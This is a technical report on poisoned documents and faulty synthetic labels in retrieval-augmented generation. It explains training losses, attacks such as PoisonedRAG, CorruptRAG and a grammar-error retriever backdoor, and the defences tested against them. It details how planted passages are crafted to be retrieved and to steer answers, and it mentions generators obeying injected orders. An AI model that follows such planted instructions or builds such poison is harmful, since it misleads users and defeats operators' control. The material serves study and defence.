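# Poisoned documents and faulty synthetic labels in retrieval training, and the defences against them

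## How retrievers and generators are trained, and where outside text gets in

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a searchable collection of documents, or corpus. One trained model, the retriever, scores the passages in the corpus against the user's query and returns the best few. Another, the generator, is the language model that writes an answer from those passages. Customer-service assistants and research tools use RAG largely because their owners can update the documents without retraining a model.

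Retrievers and generators both learn from text that strangers can write, and increasingly from labels that other models produce. In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants a document in the corpus to change the system's answers without changing the models. Training-data poisoning changes the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, through planted or altered training examples. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs both, and treats altering the training pairs and planting the passages as separate steps. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker.

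A help-desk assistant for a company that sells home routers might search a corpus of manuals written by staff, support tickets written by customers, and public web pages that anybody can write. If a customer types "wifi keeps dropping since the update", the passage that would help is in a manual, under the title "Restoring a stable wireless connection after a firmware upgrade".

### How a retriever scores a passage

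Keyword search does badly on this query. BM25, the standard keyword formula, gives higher scores to passages that share words with the query, especially rare words, and the manual's title has almost none of the customer's words. Dense retrieval compares learned representations instead. A bi-encoder (also called a dual encoder) turns the query and each passage into separate vectors, or lists of numbers. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used two separate copies of the language model BERT, one for questions and one for passages, to turn each text into 768 numbers.

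A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so the company can compute the vectors for all its documents in advance and store them in an index. *RocketQA* (2020), a paper on training such retrievers, gives this as the practical reason for encoding queries and passages separately. Karpukhin and colleagues indexed about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, so they only had to encode the question when one arrived.

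A bi-encoder has to compress each passage before the question is known, and it has no attention between query and document (*Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders*, 2023). A cross-encoder takes both texts as a single input, so it can relate each word of the query to each word of the passage. But it needs a full run of the model for every pair of texts, and 21 million runs per question is impractical. Most systems therefore use the bi-encoder to fetch a shortlist and a cross-encoder, called a reranker in this role, to order it. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reranker is a language model that receives the query and the document together, and the score comes from how probable "yes" is as its next word compared with "no".

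Researchers usually measure the resulting order with nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. The metric divides each relevant passage's credit by log₂(k + 1), where k is its rank, then adds these values and divides the total by the best total that any ordering could reach. If the help-desk query has one relevant passage, a system scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 for anything below tenth. The reported figure is an average over many test queries, so it can hide severe damage to a few of them.

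Some papers report the score on a scale of 0 to 1, and others on a scale of 0 to 100. *PETRA* (Dubovikov, El Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), a dataset and training pipeline for petroleum-engineering search, reports a rise from 0.703 to 0.763, while *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) uses the 0-to-100 scale. In this report, one point means 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the PETRA gain is six points.

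Cross-encoders are usually more accurate than embedding models, but not always. Zhang and colleagues reranked the top 100 results from their smallest embedding model, which alone scored an nDCG@10 of 75.4 on twelve code-search tasks. Their 4-billion-parameter reranker raised the score to 81.2, but their 0.6-billion-parameter reranker, the same size as the embedding model, lowered it to 73.4.

### Learning from right and wrong passages

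A training example for a retriever consists of a query, a passage that carries the label "relevant" (the positive) and one or more passages that count as irrelevant (the negatives). Most dense retrievers learn from such examples by minimising a contrastive loss:

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) ]

L is the loss for one query, and lower is better. s⁺ is the retriever's current score for the positive, and sᵢ is its score for passage i, where i runs over the positive and all the negatives. The exponential function exp makes every term greater than zero, Σᵢ adds the terms up, and log is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a positive number that the developer sets. A smaller τ makes small differences in scores matter more. Karpukhin and colleagues left τ out, which is the same as setting it to 1. Zhang and colleagues included it and scored with cosine similarity, the inner product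 of vectors scaled to length one.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the retriever scores the manual passage 0.8, a customer's ticket 0.7 and a web page about printers 0.3. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 20, so the manual passage holds 73% of the total and the loss is 0.32. Training adjusts the weights to raise the manual passage's score and lower the other two. The downward push on each negative is proportional to its share of the total, so the ticket gets about 55 times as much as the printer page.

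So the choice of negatives matters a great deal. In-batch negatives require no extra passages, because the developer processes many queries at once and uses each query's positive as a negative for all the others. Karpukhin and colleagues used batches of 128, which gave every question 127 negatives, and computed all the scores with a single matrix multiplication. Most in-batch negatives are easy, however. For example, the help-desk retriever learns little about dropped connections from a passage about invoices.

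Hard negatives are passages that resemble the query or the positive passage but do not answer the query. Karpukhin and colleagues added one per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) collected the top 200 BM25 answers for each of 1.25 million queries and scored them with a cross-encoder. Dubovikov and colleagues had a language model write hard negatives, for instance by swapping one entity in a correct passage for another, or by keeping the context and leaving out the key value.

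The ticket in the example may contain a good fix even though nobody has labelled it. Karpukhin and colleagues state that passages outside the labelled set count as irrelevant by default. The ticket is then a false negative, a relevant passage labelled "irrelevant", and because it scores high it receives nearly all of the downward push. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, trace the problem to popular training sets such as MS MARCO, for which an assessor looked at a few passages per query, marked the relevant ones and never judged the rest. As one guard against this, Zhang and colleagues drop a negative from the loss if it scores more than 0.1 above the positive. A later section covers how common such errors are and how well corrections work.

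Positives can be wrong too. Karpukhin and colleagues had only questions and answers for three of their five datasets, so they used the highest-ranked BM25 result that contained the answer string as the positive. This rule will sometimes pick a false positive, a passage that contains the answer string for an unrelated reason.

Training pairs often come from the open web. Dinzinger and colleagues built their dataset of 198 million question-answer pairs by crawling websites for pages with FAQ markup, a standard tag that tells search engines where the questions and answers are. Whoever runs such a site writes both the question and the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier embedding models drew many of their pairs from question-and-answer forums and academic papers. A retriever doesn't need millions of pairs. With 1,000 examples, the one that Karpukhin and colleagues trained outperformed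 BM25 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. This helps a company that trains on its own small set, but each bad pair is also a larger share of the training data.

### Labels that other models write

The router company has manuals and tickets but no list of which passage answers which query, and having people make one is slow. It can instead use synthetic labels, which are queries, relevance judgements, scores or answers that a model writes and a developer uses as training data. A model that writes these labels is called a teacher.

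One kind of synthetic label is a query that a language model writes for an existing passage, which then becomes the positive for that query. Dubovikov and colleagues generated questions, statements of fact and short keyword searches for each passage, and a second check by a language model removed 2.4% of them as vague or unsupported. Zhang and colleagues made about 150 million pairs this way from documents in the underlying Qwen3 language model's training data. They kept about 12 million of the best for a second stage of training, selecting pairs whose query and passage vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter checks only whether the query and passage match, so a false passage with a matching query passes as easily as a true one.

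*PIXELRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches screenshots of web pages. Its whole training set comes from the collection it searches, and a language model is the only annotator. If the help desk builds its training set the same way, a customer who files a ticket can create a training pair without access to the training set. The model reads the ticket, writes a query that the ticket answers, and labels the ticket relevant.

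A relevance grade is a language model's judgement of whether an existing passage is relevant to an existing query. Thakur and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, which hard negatives in existing training sets were actually relevant, then used the larger GPT-4o to recheck the ones it flagged. In *PIXELRAG*, a language model also checks each candidate negative, and the developers discard those that answer the query. The grade determines whether a passage is treated as a positive or a negative in the loss, or whether it is removed from the training data.

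Teacher scores are finer. The teacher, often a cross-encoder, gives each passage a number, and the developer trains a faster student model to imitate the numbers. The score files of Dinzinger and colleagues serve this purpose. One common loss for it, Margin MSE, is the squared difference between two gaps:

L = [ (s⁺ − s⁻) − (t⁺ − t⁻) ]²

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the student's scores for the positive and a negative, and t⁺ and t⁻ are the teacher's. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a learned factor to correct for the two models' different scales. The student in the earlier example scored the manual passage 0.8 and the ticket 0.7, a gap of 0.10. If the teacher scores them 0.90 and 0.85, its gap is only 0.05, so training narrows the student's gap, whereas the contrastive loss would have widened it. A good teacher therefore reduces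 the effect of a false negative, but if the teacher makes a consistent mistake, the student is trained to reproduce it.

Testing the student on more labels from the same source does not show whether it improves retrieval. Dubovikov and colleagues report early training recipes that reached high accuracy on held-out synthetic labels but failed to improve retrieval.

### Training the generator

A generator learns from triples of question, retrieved passages and answer. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

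L = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, D, a₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)

where q is the question, D the retrieved passages, aₜ the answer's t-th token (a word or piece of a word) and P the probability that the model gives that token after everything before it. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained generators this way on five retrieved Wikipedia passages per question. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page, the share of answers that matched the reference exactly rose from 10.3% to 28.4%. Training only the retriever brought it to 11.1%.

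Developers differ in how they fill D. In *AccurateRAG* (2025), it contains the passage the question is based on, shuffled together with the retriever's other top results. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) adds distractors, which are passages that do not help answer the question, and trains the model to ignore them and quote from the passage that does. This training gives the model no practice in doubting a passage that is on topic but false.

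The passages in D are input, and the loss normally covers only the output. *RA-DIT* (2023) and *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) both compute it on the output tokens alone, and *RAGShaper* (2026), which trains models to search in several steps, masks the retrieved text out of the loss. The generator therefore does not directly learn to reproduce a false sentence in a retrieved web page. The sentence still affects the weights if the training answer repeats it, which may well happen when a model wrote the answers from the passages. It also affects them more indirectly, because training rewards the generator for relying on passages like that one.

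Reference answers can also train the retriever. Lawton and colleagues tested joint training methods that reward the retriever for finding passages that make the reference answer more probable. These methods have the advantage of needing no relevance labels, but a wrong reference answer teaches the retriever to look for passages that support it.

### Where outside text enters

After training, the retrieved passages still go into the generator's prompt with every question. Lawton and colleagues used a template that is a single piece of text, with an instruction to answer from the context, followed by the passages, the question and a space for the answer. *RA-DIT* puts the word "Background:" before the retrieved text and a blank line after it. Many deployed assistants also have a system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and which the model is trained to rank above other input.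 The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

If a web page gives a wrong reset procedure, the assistant will repeat it. A page can also contain an order addressed to the assistant, such as to send every customer to a certain link. If the generator follows that order, this is called indirect prompt injection. Fact-checking would catch the wrong procedure but might miss the order, because an order is neither true nor false.

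Faulty text can be accidental or deliberate. An old manual with an outdated reset procedure is an honest error, while a ticket that advertises a fraudster's phone number as the company's support line is poison. Text can also act as an instruction by accident. A customer may write "please close my account" in a ticket for a human agent, and a generator given that ticket months later may follow the request as a command. Honest errors tend to be scattered, so more data or a second opinion can dilute them. An attacker can choose the query, the wording and the number of copies, and can plan around a check that works well on ordinary mistakes.

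What the company has to do afterwards depends on where the text went. Suppose the assistant quotes the fraudster's ticket on Tuesday, and staff delete the ticket and its vector on Wednesday. Later answers are clean unless the company retrained its retriever on Tuesday night with queries that a model had written from the tickets. In that case, the ticket and its query have already changed the retriever's weights, and deleting the ticket doesn't reverse the change. They may even have left a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a query contains a certain trigger. The table sets out the five entry points on this basis.

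| Entry point | Who can write there | Where the damage sits | Does deleting the document repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Staff who edit manuals, customers who file tickets, owners of public web pages | In any answer for which the retriever returns the passage; the weights stay the same | Yes, once the index has also dropped the passage's vector and any copies, unless training has already used the passage |
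| Training pairs | Website owners and forum users whose pages a crawler collects; models that write queries; authors of the passages those models read | In the retriever's weights | No. The developer has to remove the pair and retrain, or go back to an earlier version of the model |
| Labels | Human assessors and teacher models; indirectly, anyone whose text a teacher grades | In the weights of the retriever or reranker | No. The developer has to correct the label and retrain |
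| Generator training text | Authors of the questions, passages and answers, including models that write answers | In the generator's weights | No. The developer has to remove the example, and any answer derived from it, and retrain |
| Prompt | The developer, the user, and anyone whose passage the retriever returns | In the current answer, and in any action that the assistant takes because of it | Yes for later answers, unless the system has saved the text in its memory or its system prompt; an answer already sent stays sent |

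## Planted documents in the search index

The help desk in the previous section indexes tickets from any customer, so an attacker can poison its corpus by filing one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists other ways to poison a corpus. An attacker can edit Wikipedia pages, or post fake news and host websites if the corpus comes from the internet. An insider can add a file to a company's private collection. The paper cites an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

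### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues give two conditions that a planted document must meet to affect the generator's answer. Under the retrieval condition, the document must rank among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question. Under the generation condition, it must lead the generator to the attacker's answer.

Suppose a fraudster wants the help desk to answer "wifi keeps dropping since the update" with the fraudster's phone number, presented as the company's support line. In the earlier example, the retriever scored the manual passage 0.8, an honest ticket 0.7 and a web page about printers 0.3. If the system passes the top three passages to the generator, a planted ticket only has to score above 0.3 to be included. Tickets also tend to score well because customers write them in much the same words as they type into the search box.

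A ticket containing only the customer's question would score very high but do little harm, because it contains no answer. A ticket that gave the false number in a complaint about an invoice would contain the answer, but the retriever would not return it for a question about wifi. Because the two aims can conflict, Zou and colleagues build each document from two parts. They first write a part that would make the model give the attacker's answer if it were the only passage in the prompt, then add a part that brings the whole text close to the target question. An attacker who cannot see the retriever uses the target question as the second part, while one who has the retriever's weights can optimise the wording instead.

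The attack success rate is the share of target questions on which both conditions hold and the attacker's answer comes out:

ASR = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ G(Qᵢ, topₖ(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. D is the clean corpus, Γ is the set of planted documents, and topₖ is the k passages the retriever returns from the two combined. G is the generator's answer, and 1[·] equals 1 if that answer matches Rᵢ and 0 otherwise. Several papers measure only whether a planted document reaches the top 10 or 20 results. This measure gives an upper limit on the number of changed answers, provided the generator reads no further down the list.

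### From nonsense passages to a single fluent one

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied the retrieval condition alone. They wanted passages that a dense retriever would return for many questions at once, including questions that the attacker had never seen. Each passage a was the solution to

a = argmaxₐ′ (1/|Q|) Σ_q E_Q(q) · E_P(a′)

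where Q is a set of training questions, q runs over that set, and E_Q and E_P are the encoders that turn questions and passages into vectors. The search began with a random passage from the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps it picked one token at random and replaced it with the token that, according to the gradient, would raise the average score most. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar questions together and optimised one passage per group.

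The method worked best against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs. A single 50-token passage reached the top 20 for 84% of test questions from Natural Questions, and fifty passages reached it for 99%. The same fifty passages, inserted unchanged into a collection of financial documents, reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the questions there. Retrievers trained on labelled pairs were more resistant. Against the version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever trained on Natural Questions, fifty passages succeeded on 18.8% of questions, although 500 passages succeeded on at least half of questions against every dense retriever in that comparison. An attacker could also include a message in the passages. Ten passages with a conspiracy slogan fixed at the start of each still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions.

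These passages were visibly unnatural and depended on one particular retriever. Passages optimised for one version of Contriever almost never worked against another, and BM25 returned none of them.

Zou and colleagues targeted one question at a time instead of many, using readable text. They planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones from the Natural Questions corpus, and the language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. The attacker could not see or query the retriever or the language model. Five other attacks they tried on the same questions each succeeded on less than 70% of them.

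Five planted texts can outnumber the correct passages or push them out entirely, because the generator usually reads only a handful of passages. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge the top five results for 50 Natural Questions queries in a clean system. For most queries, fewer than three of the five were relevant. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one text per question. To override correct passages in the same prompt, the text presents the correct answer as out of date, which exploits language models' tendency to favour information that looks recent. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary-looking knowledge so that it also affects related questions.

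CorruptRAG's attacker has to know the correct answer beforehand, but can usually get it by asking the system. The paper reports a higher success rate than four earlier attacks on three datasets. A help desk is a good target because firmware updates often make old instructions obsolete, so a document claiming that an instruction is outdated looks normal.

### Richer corpora, longer pipelines and newer retrievers

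The 97% figure comes from a system in which correct passages were scarce and retrieved passages went straight to the generator. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when correct passages are plentiful in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark covers 13 attacks, some designed to produce a false answer and others to make the system refuse to answer. On the original Natural Questions corpus, PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever produced the attacker's answer on 62% of target questions. The rate fell to 11% after the researchers added a moderate number of correct passages, and to 3% after they added many. The share of correct answers rose from 27% to 65% and then 89%.

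The rate for CorruptRAG's rewritten version fell less, from 88% to 50% and then 20%. The benchmark set its own number of planted texts, so these rates do not measure the single-document attack. Retrieving more passages did not help on the original corpus, presumably because few correct ones were left to find. The router company would get uneven protection, because it may have ten pages on dropped connections but only one on a rare error code, which an attacker could target.

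Deployed systems also usually cut documents into chunks before indexing them, and many rerank the results with a cross-encoder. The early tests left out these steps. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks with and without them. With GPT-4o as the generator and Natural Questions as the test set, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer on 88% of questions when these steps were left out and on 13% when they were included. The best of the three older attacks in the comparison succeeded on 32% when they were included.

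Their explanation is that chunking separates the part of a document that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the answer, and a reranker then ranks chunks higher if they answer the question on their own. To measure this separation, they divided the best chunk's retrieval score by the whole document's score. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with chunks of 128 characters (about twenty words), while the reranker reliably promoted only chunks from documents with a ratio of at least 0.70. But with chunks of 512 characters, still shorter than the 100-word passages that Karpukhin and colleagues indexed, the ratio was around 0.7. A system with larger chunks may well offer less protection than the drop to 13% suggests.

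The protection also disappears once the attacker plans for it. Nie and colleagues built an attack that optimises a document against several chunk sizes and a stand-in reranker at the same time, so that each chunk matches the question and contains the false answer. Its success rate was 92% in the full pipeline, but fell to 14%, about the level of the older attacks, when they optimised for retrieval alone. Their main setting gives the attacker open models of the same general design as the victim's. Their success measure is also generous. In the simple pipeline, PoisonedRAG counts as successful on 88% of questions while the correct answer appears on 33%, so if both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers.

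In *RIPRAG*, Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that works by trial and error, without knowledge of the system. The attacker plants a document, asks the target question and checks whether the false answer comes back, then uses the result as a reward to train a small language model to write better documents. A second reward, for similarity to the question and for mentioning the false answer, lets training continue while every attempt still fails. They tested the attack with one planted document per question against a pipeline that merged the results of two embedding models and reranked them. Across three datasets and four generators, their attack produced the false answer on 49% to 100% of questions, compared with 15% to 59% for PoisonedRAG.

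This attacker has to plant documents and ask questions repeatedly, which the system's owner can notice. The attack also depends on how quickly new documents become searchable. If the help desk rebuilds its index every night, a fraudster gets one round of feedback a day.

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the broad attack of Zhong and colleagues on newer retrievers built from large language models, with full access to each model's weights. Fifty optimised passages reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of test questions with Contriever, depending on the dataset, but for only 0% to 24% with most of the LLM-based retrievers. The figure for one of them, Linq, was 44% on HotpotQA. Passages optimised for one model succeeded on fewer than 1% of questions when used against another. Li and colleagues attribute much of Contriever's weakness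 to scoring by inner product, which lets an optimised passage score higher simply by having a very long vector.

However, these results concern nonsense passages meant to match many questions, so they do not show that the newer retrievers resist a readable document written for one question. One of the two embedding models in the pipeline that Xi and colleagues attacked was itself LLM-based. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents that repeated the target question, and checked only the top ten results. With BGE-small, a small dense retriever, at least one planted document reached the top ten for every question on two scientific and medical datasets. On one of them, nDCG@10 fell from 0.713 to 0.269. BM25, which had returned none of the passages that Zhong and colleagues made, returned a planted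 document for 100% of questions on one dataset and 88% on the other.

A fraudster will rarely know exactly what a customer will type, so Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only some of the question's words. They tested these on a pipeline that combines BM25 with an older statistical method of comparing meanings. On 162 longer questions, documents with two randomly chosen content words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. Documents with four such words, about 40% of the content words in these questions, reached it 89.5% of the time.

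In all of these experiments, the researchers poisoned the corpus themselves. The results show what a planted document can do once it is in the index, but provide little evidence of how often anybody succeeds in planting one. Sung and colleagues describe their conditions as stress assumptions and state that they are not estimates of how often such attacks occur.

### Filters that act at answer time

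A system's owner can filter passages after the retriever finds them and before the generator reads them. Each filter relies on an assumption about how planted text differs from honest text.

The simplest defence is a perplexity check. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and high values indicate odd or garbled writing, so the check works only if planted text reads badly. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) measured an average perplexity of 143 for clean documents from Natural Questions. Documents with words optimised against one retriever averaged 5,726, which is easy to catch. Documents with the target question pasted in averaged 119, and documents that a language model had paraphrased to attract the retriever averaged 74. Because both averages were lower than that of the clean text, no upper limit on perplexity could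 have caught these attacks without also removing most honest documents.

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two filters that examine the retriever's scores. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors in every combination of k fragments. It then runs the search once per combination and keeps the documents that come up most often. The method assumes that the attacker's words sit in a few fragments, and that one such fragment does no harm when averaged with clean ones. Five fragments taken three at a time give ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, only three combinations contain both, and the other seven outvote them. If three are poisoned, seven combinations contain at least two, and the vote fails.

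RAGMask hides short stretches of a document one at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by more than a set amount, RAGMask removes that stretch and ranks the document again. This assumes that a planted document's rank depends on a few words.

Against every attack tested, both filters reduced the share of questions for which the retriever returned a planted document. One of these attacks was new and trains a language model to rephrase a document so that the retriever returns it without the question appearing in the text. But that training rewards only similarity to the question and the original document, and low word overlap with the question. Because it doesn't reward getting past RAGPart or RAGMask, the result is weak evidence of how the filters would perform against an attacker who knows about them. The planted documents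 were also randomly chosen irrelevant texts with words added to attract the retriever. Pathmanathan and colleagues state that their filters cannot stop a false document that is about the question, such as one that names Berlin as the capital of France. The fraudster's ticket is such a document if it is about dropped wifi from beginning to end.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks on retrieved passages. The first computes new vectors for the passages with a second embedding model, clusters them and keeps the largest cluster, on the assumption that planted passages are in the minority. The second discards any passage whose opening words largely repeat the question. The third has a language model answer the question without any passages, then discards passages that clearly contradict that answer. The table gives the share of 100 Natural Questions queries for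 which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Checks in use | Planted text repeats the question | Planted text paraphrases the question | Planted text optimised with access to the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 45% | about 74% |
| Clusters and word overlap | 3% | 32% | 53% |
| All three | 9% | 15% | 28% |

The paraphrase column comes from a separate run, in which the undefended system gave the attacker's answer on 55% of questions when the planted text repeated the question. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on retrieval, since on average 4.97 of the five planted passages still made the top 50. However, it defeats the word-overlap check, which on its own had cut the rate of attacker's answers from 67% to 4%. Bin Munir and colleagues also found no significant difference when they replaced the second embedding model with the retriever's own, so using a separate model contributed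 little.

The third check helps against paraphrase, but it adds 16 to 19 seconds per question and depends on the language model already knowing the answer. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time and let all the passages through. The model may not know a router company's support number or firmware instructions either. The clustering step also needs enough passages to work. When the retriever supplied only five, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions despite the filter. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know the second embedding model or the filter's thresholds.

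RobustRAG, an isolate-then-aggregate method from 2024, has the generator answer the question from each passage separately, then builds the final answer from keywords that enough of those answers share. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it. The method has a mathematical guarantee that holds for up to a set number of corrupted passages, whatever they contain. An attacker who knows the method therefore gains little from better wording and has to plant more documents.

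Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this defence needs correct passages that are each sufficient alone, enough of them among the results, and a separate run of the language model for each passage. The first requirement fails on questions that combine facts from several pages. The count of relevant passages in the CorruptRAG paper suggests that the second often fails too. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified re-implementation of RobustRAG against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, the system gave the attacker's answer to 2% of questions and the correct answer to 63%. On HotpotQA, which needs several pages per question, it gave the attacker's answer to 1% but the correct answer to only 5%. With a different threshold and just 30 questions, the HotpotQA figures were 3% and 67%, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the setting. The 31 to 36 model calls per question are harder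 to avoid.

No filter solved the problem in broader comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of seven defences, methods for detecting planted texts had a negligible effect on most attacks. Combining detection with changes to the prompt worked best, but only partly. Nie and colleagues tested their chunk-aware attack against four published defences, again with GPT-4o and Natural Questions. The system still gave the attacker's answer to 69% to 84% of questions, compared with 92% without a defence, even though the attack had not been designed with any of the four defences in mind.

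### From the index into the training set

None of these experiments change the retriever's weights. But many developers take their training examples from the same collection that the retriever searches, so a planted document can also affect the weights, by at least three routes. The experiments in this section didn't test any of these routes, so what follows is inferred from the training methods in the previous section.

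One route is hard-negative mining, which treats high-scoring passages as irrelevant unless they have been marked relevant. Suppose the planted ticket scores 0.85 for the wifi query, the manual 0.8 and the honest ticket 0.7. With the temperature still at 0.1, training pushes the planted ticket's score down about four and a half times as strongly as the honest ticket's, which works against the fraudster. The planted ticket could still do damage if the retriever learns to give lower scores to honest text that is phrased like a customer's question. If the developer uses a language model to look for negatives that are actually relevant, the model may flag the planted ticket as answering the query, and the developer may then move it to the positives.

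Synthetic queries give the attacker a more direct route, because the planted ticket becomes the positive example for whatever query the language model writes from it. If the ticket was written to match the wifi question, the model will probably write a similar query, and training will then raise the ticket's score for that question. If the company trains on 1,000 examples, five such tickets make up 0.5% of the training set.

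The last route is through usage logs. Some search systems record which results people click and later use those results as positives. Users will see a planted document that meets the retrieval condition, and some will click on it. The attacker can click on it too, which would take little extra effort for the kind of attacker Xi and colleagues describe, who already asks the target question repeatedly.

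Experiments that alter training pairs directly have tested how much a bad pair changes a retriever once it is in the training set. The earlier steps remain untested: how often a planted document is selected from the index for a training pair, which label it receives, and whether the developer's checks remove it. Answer-time filters do not keep planted documents out of training pairs. TRIS, for example, sits between the retriever and the generator and leaves the corpus unchanged, so a planted ticket that never reaches a customer is still in the index when the company collects its next training set.

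## Poisoned training pairs and retrievers with backdoors

An attacker who gets altered examples into a retriever's training set can change how the retriever scores documents, including documents the company adds later. Long and colleagues used this to build a backdoor triggered by ordinary grammar mistakes. If the help desk trained on their altered data, its retriever would still work normally for a customer who types "wifi keeps dropping since the update". But for a customer who types "wifi keep dropping since update", it might return a page the attacker planted, even if that page doesn't mention wifi.

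### A backdoor made of grammar errors

The attacker starts with correct training pairs and adds small errors to both the query and its passage. In one of Long and colleagues' examples, the query becomes "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" and the passage describes "an 1976 American science fiction action films". The passage still answers the query, so the label "relevant" is correct, and a reviewer who checks only whether each passage answers its query will find nothing wrong. Security researchers call this a clean-label attack.

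To make the errors look natural, Long and colleagues took them from a collection of student essays in which annotators had marked 27 types of mistake, such as wrong articles, prepositions and verb forms. A program then swapped words at random at an error rate of 10%, choosing common mistakes more often than rare ones.

During training, the contrastive loss raises each altered passage's score for its altered query. The loss rewards any feature that separates the positive from the negatives. Usually this is mainly the subject matter, but the altered query and passage also have errors in common, so the retriever learns to match queries that contain errors with passages that contain them.

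The attacker then adds errors to the passages they want users to see and plants them in the corpus. When a user's query contains errors, the learned match raises the planted passages' scores. The attacker doesn't have to enter the trigger, because users supply it through their own mistakes. Long and colleagues found no precise data on errors in search queries, but cite an estimate of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails.

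In the main experiment, the researchers altered 20% of the training pairs and trained the bi-encoder of Karpukhin and colleagues on the resulting set. They planted 10,000 passages among 21 million from Wikipedia, or 0.048% of the corpus. These were randomly chosen Wikipedia passages with errors added. An attack on a query counted as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top results. Five passages picked at random from the corpus would include a planted one about 0.24% of the time.

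| Dataset | Altered training pairs (approx.) | Planted passage in top five, correct queries | Planted passage in top five, queries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 14,000 | 1.46% | 52.22% |
| TriviaQA | 12,100 | 0.79% | 41.89% |
| Natural Questions | 11,800 | 0.53% | 18.92% |
| WebQuestions | 480 | 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 220 | 0.43% | 8.79% |

An owner who tests the retriever with correct queries will probably miss the backdoor. On Natural Questions, the poisoned retriever found a correct passage in the top five for 67.4% of correct queries, compared with 68.5% for a retriever trained on clean data. For queries with errors, the poisoned retriever's figure fell to 47.9%. The main comparison does not include the clean retriever on queries with errors, so some of that drop may come from the errors themselves. In a separate test with Contriever that does include this control,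 the clean version returned a planted passage in the top five for 1.56% of queries with errors, and the poisoned version for 8.86%.

These rates are for search results only, as the experiments did not include a generator. An unrelated passage may have no effect on a generator's answer, so the attack is more useful for planting text that works whatever the question is, such as an advertisement or an instruction to the assistant. Long and colleagues also planted film reviews containing errors, which reached the top 25 slightly more often than the Wikipedia passages (14.47% compared with 11.76%). The attacker can therefore plant almost any kind of content.

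### Why the choice of negatives matters

Whether the retriever learns to match errors depends on which passages are used as negatives. Suppose an altered query has a positive with errors that scores 0.8 and one hard negative that scores 0.7, with the temperature at 0.1 as in the earlier examples. The loss is 0.31. If the retriever learns to add 0.1 whenever the query and the passage both contain errors, the positive's score rises to 0.9. A negative without errors stays at 0.7, and the loss falls to 0.13. But if the negative also has errors, its score rises to 0.8, and matching errors doesn't lower the loss because the gap between the two scores is still 0.1.

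Hard negatives come from the ordinary corpus, so almost none contain added errors. In-batch negatives come from the training pairs, so when an attacker has altered 20% of the pairs, about 25 of every 127 contain errors, and training pushes these away from the altered query. Long and colleagues tested several mixtures on WebQuestions, and in two of them removed the altered passages from the in-batch negatives to check this explanation.

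| Negatives per query | Planted passage in top 50, queries with errors | Planted passage in top 50, correct queries | Correct passage in top five, correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 14.71% | 1.67% | 51.13% |
| 127 in-batch, altered ones removed | 25.69% | 7.04% | 46.41% |
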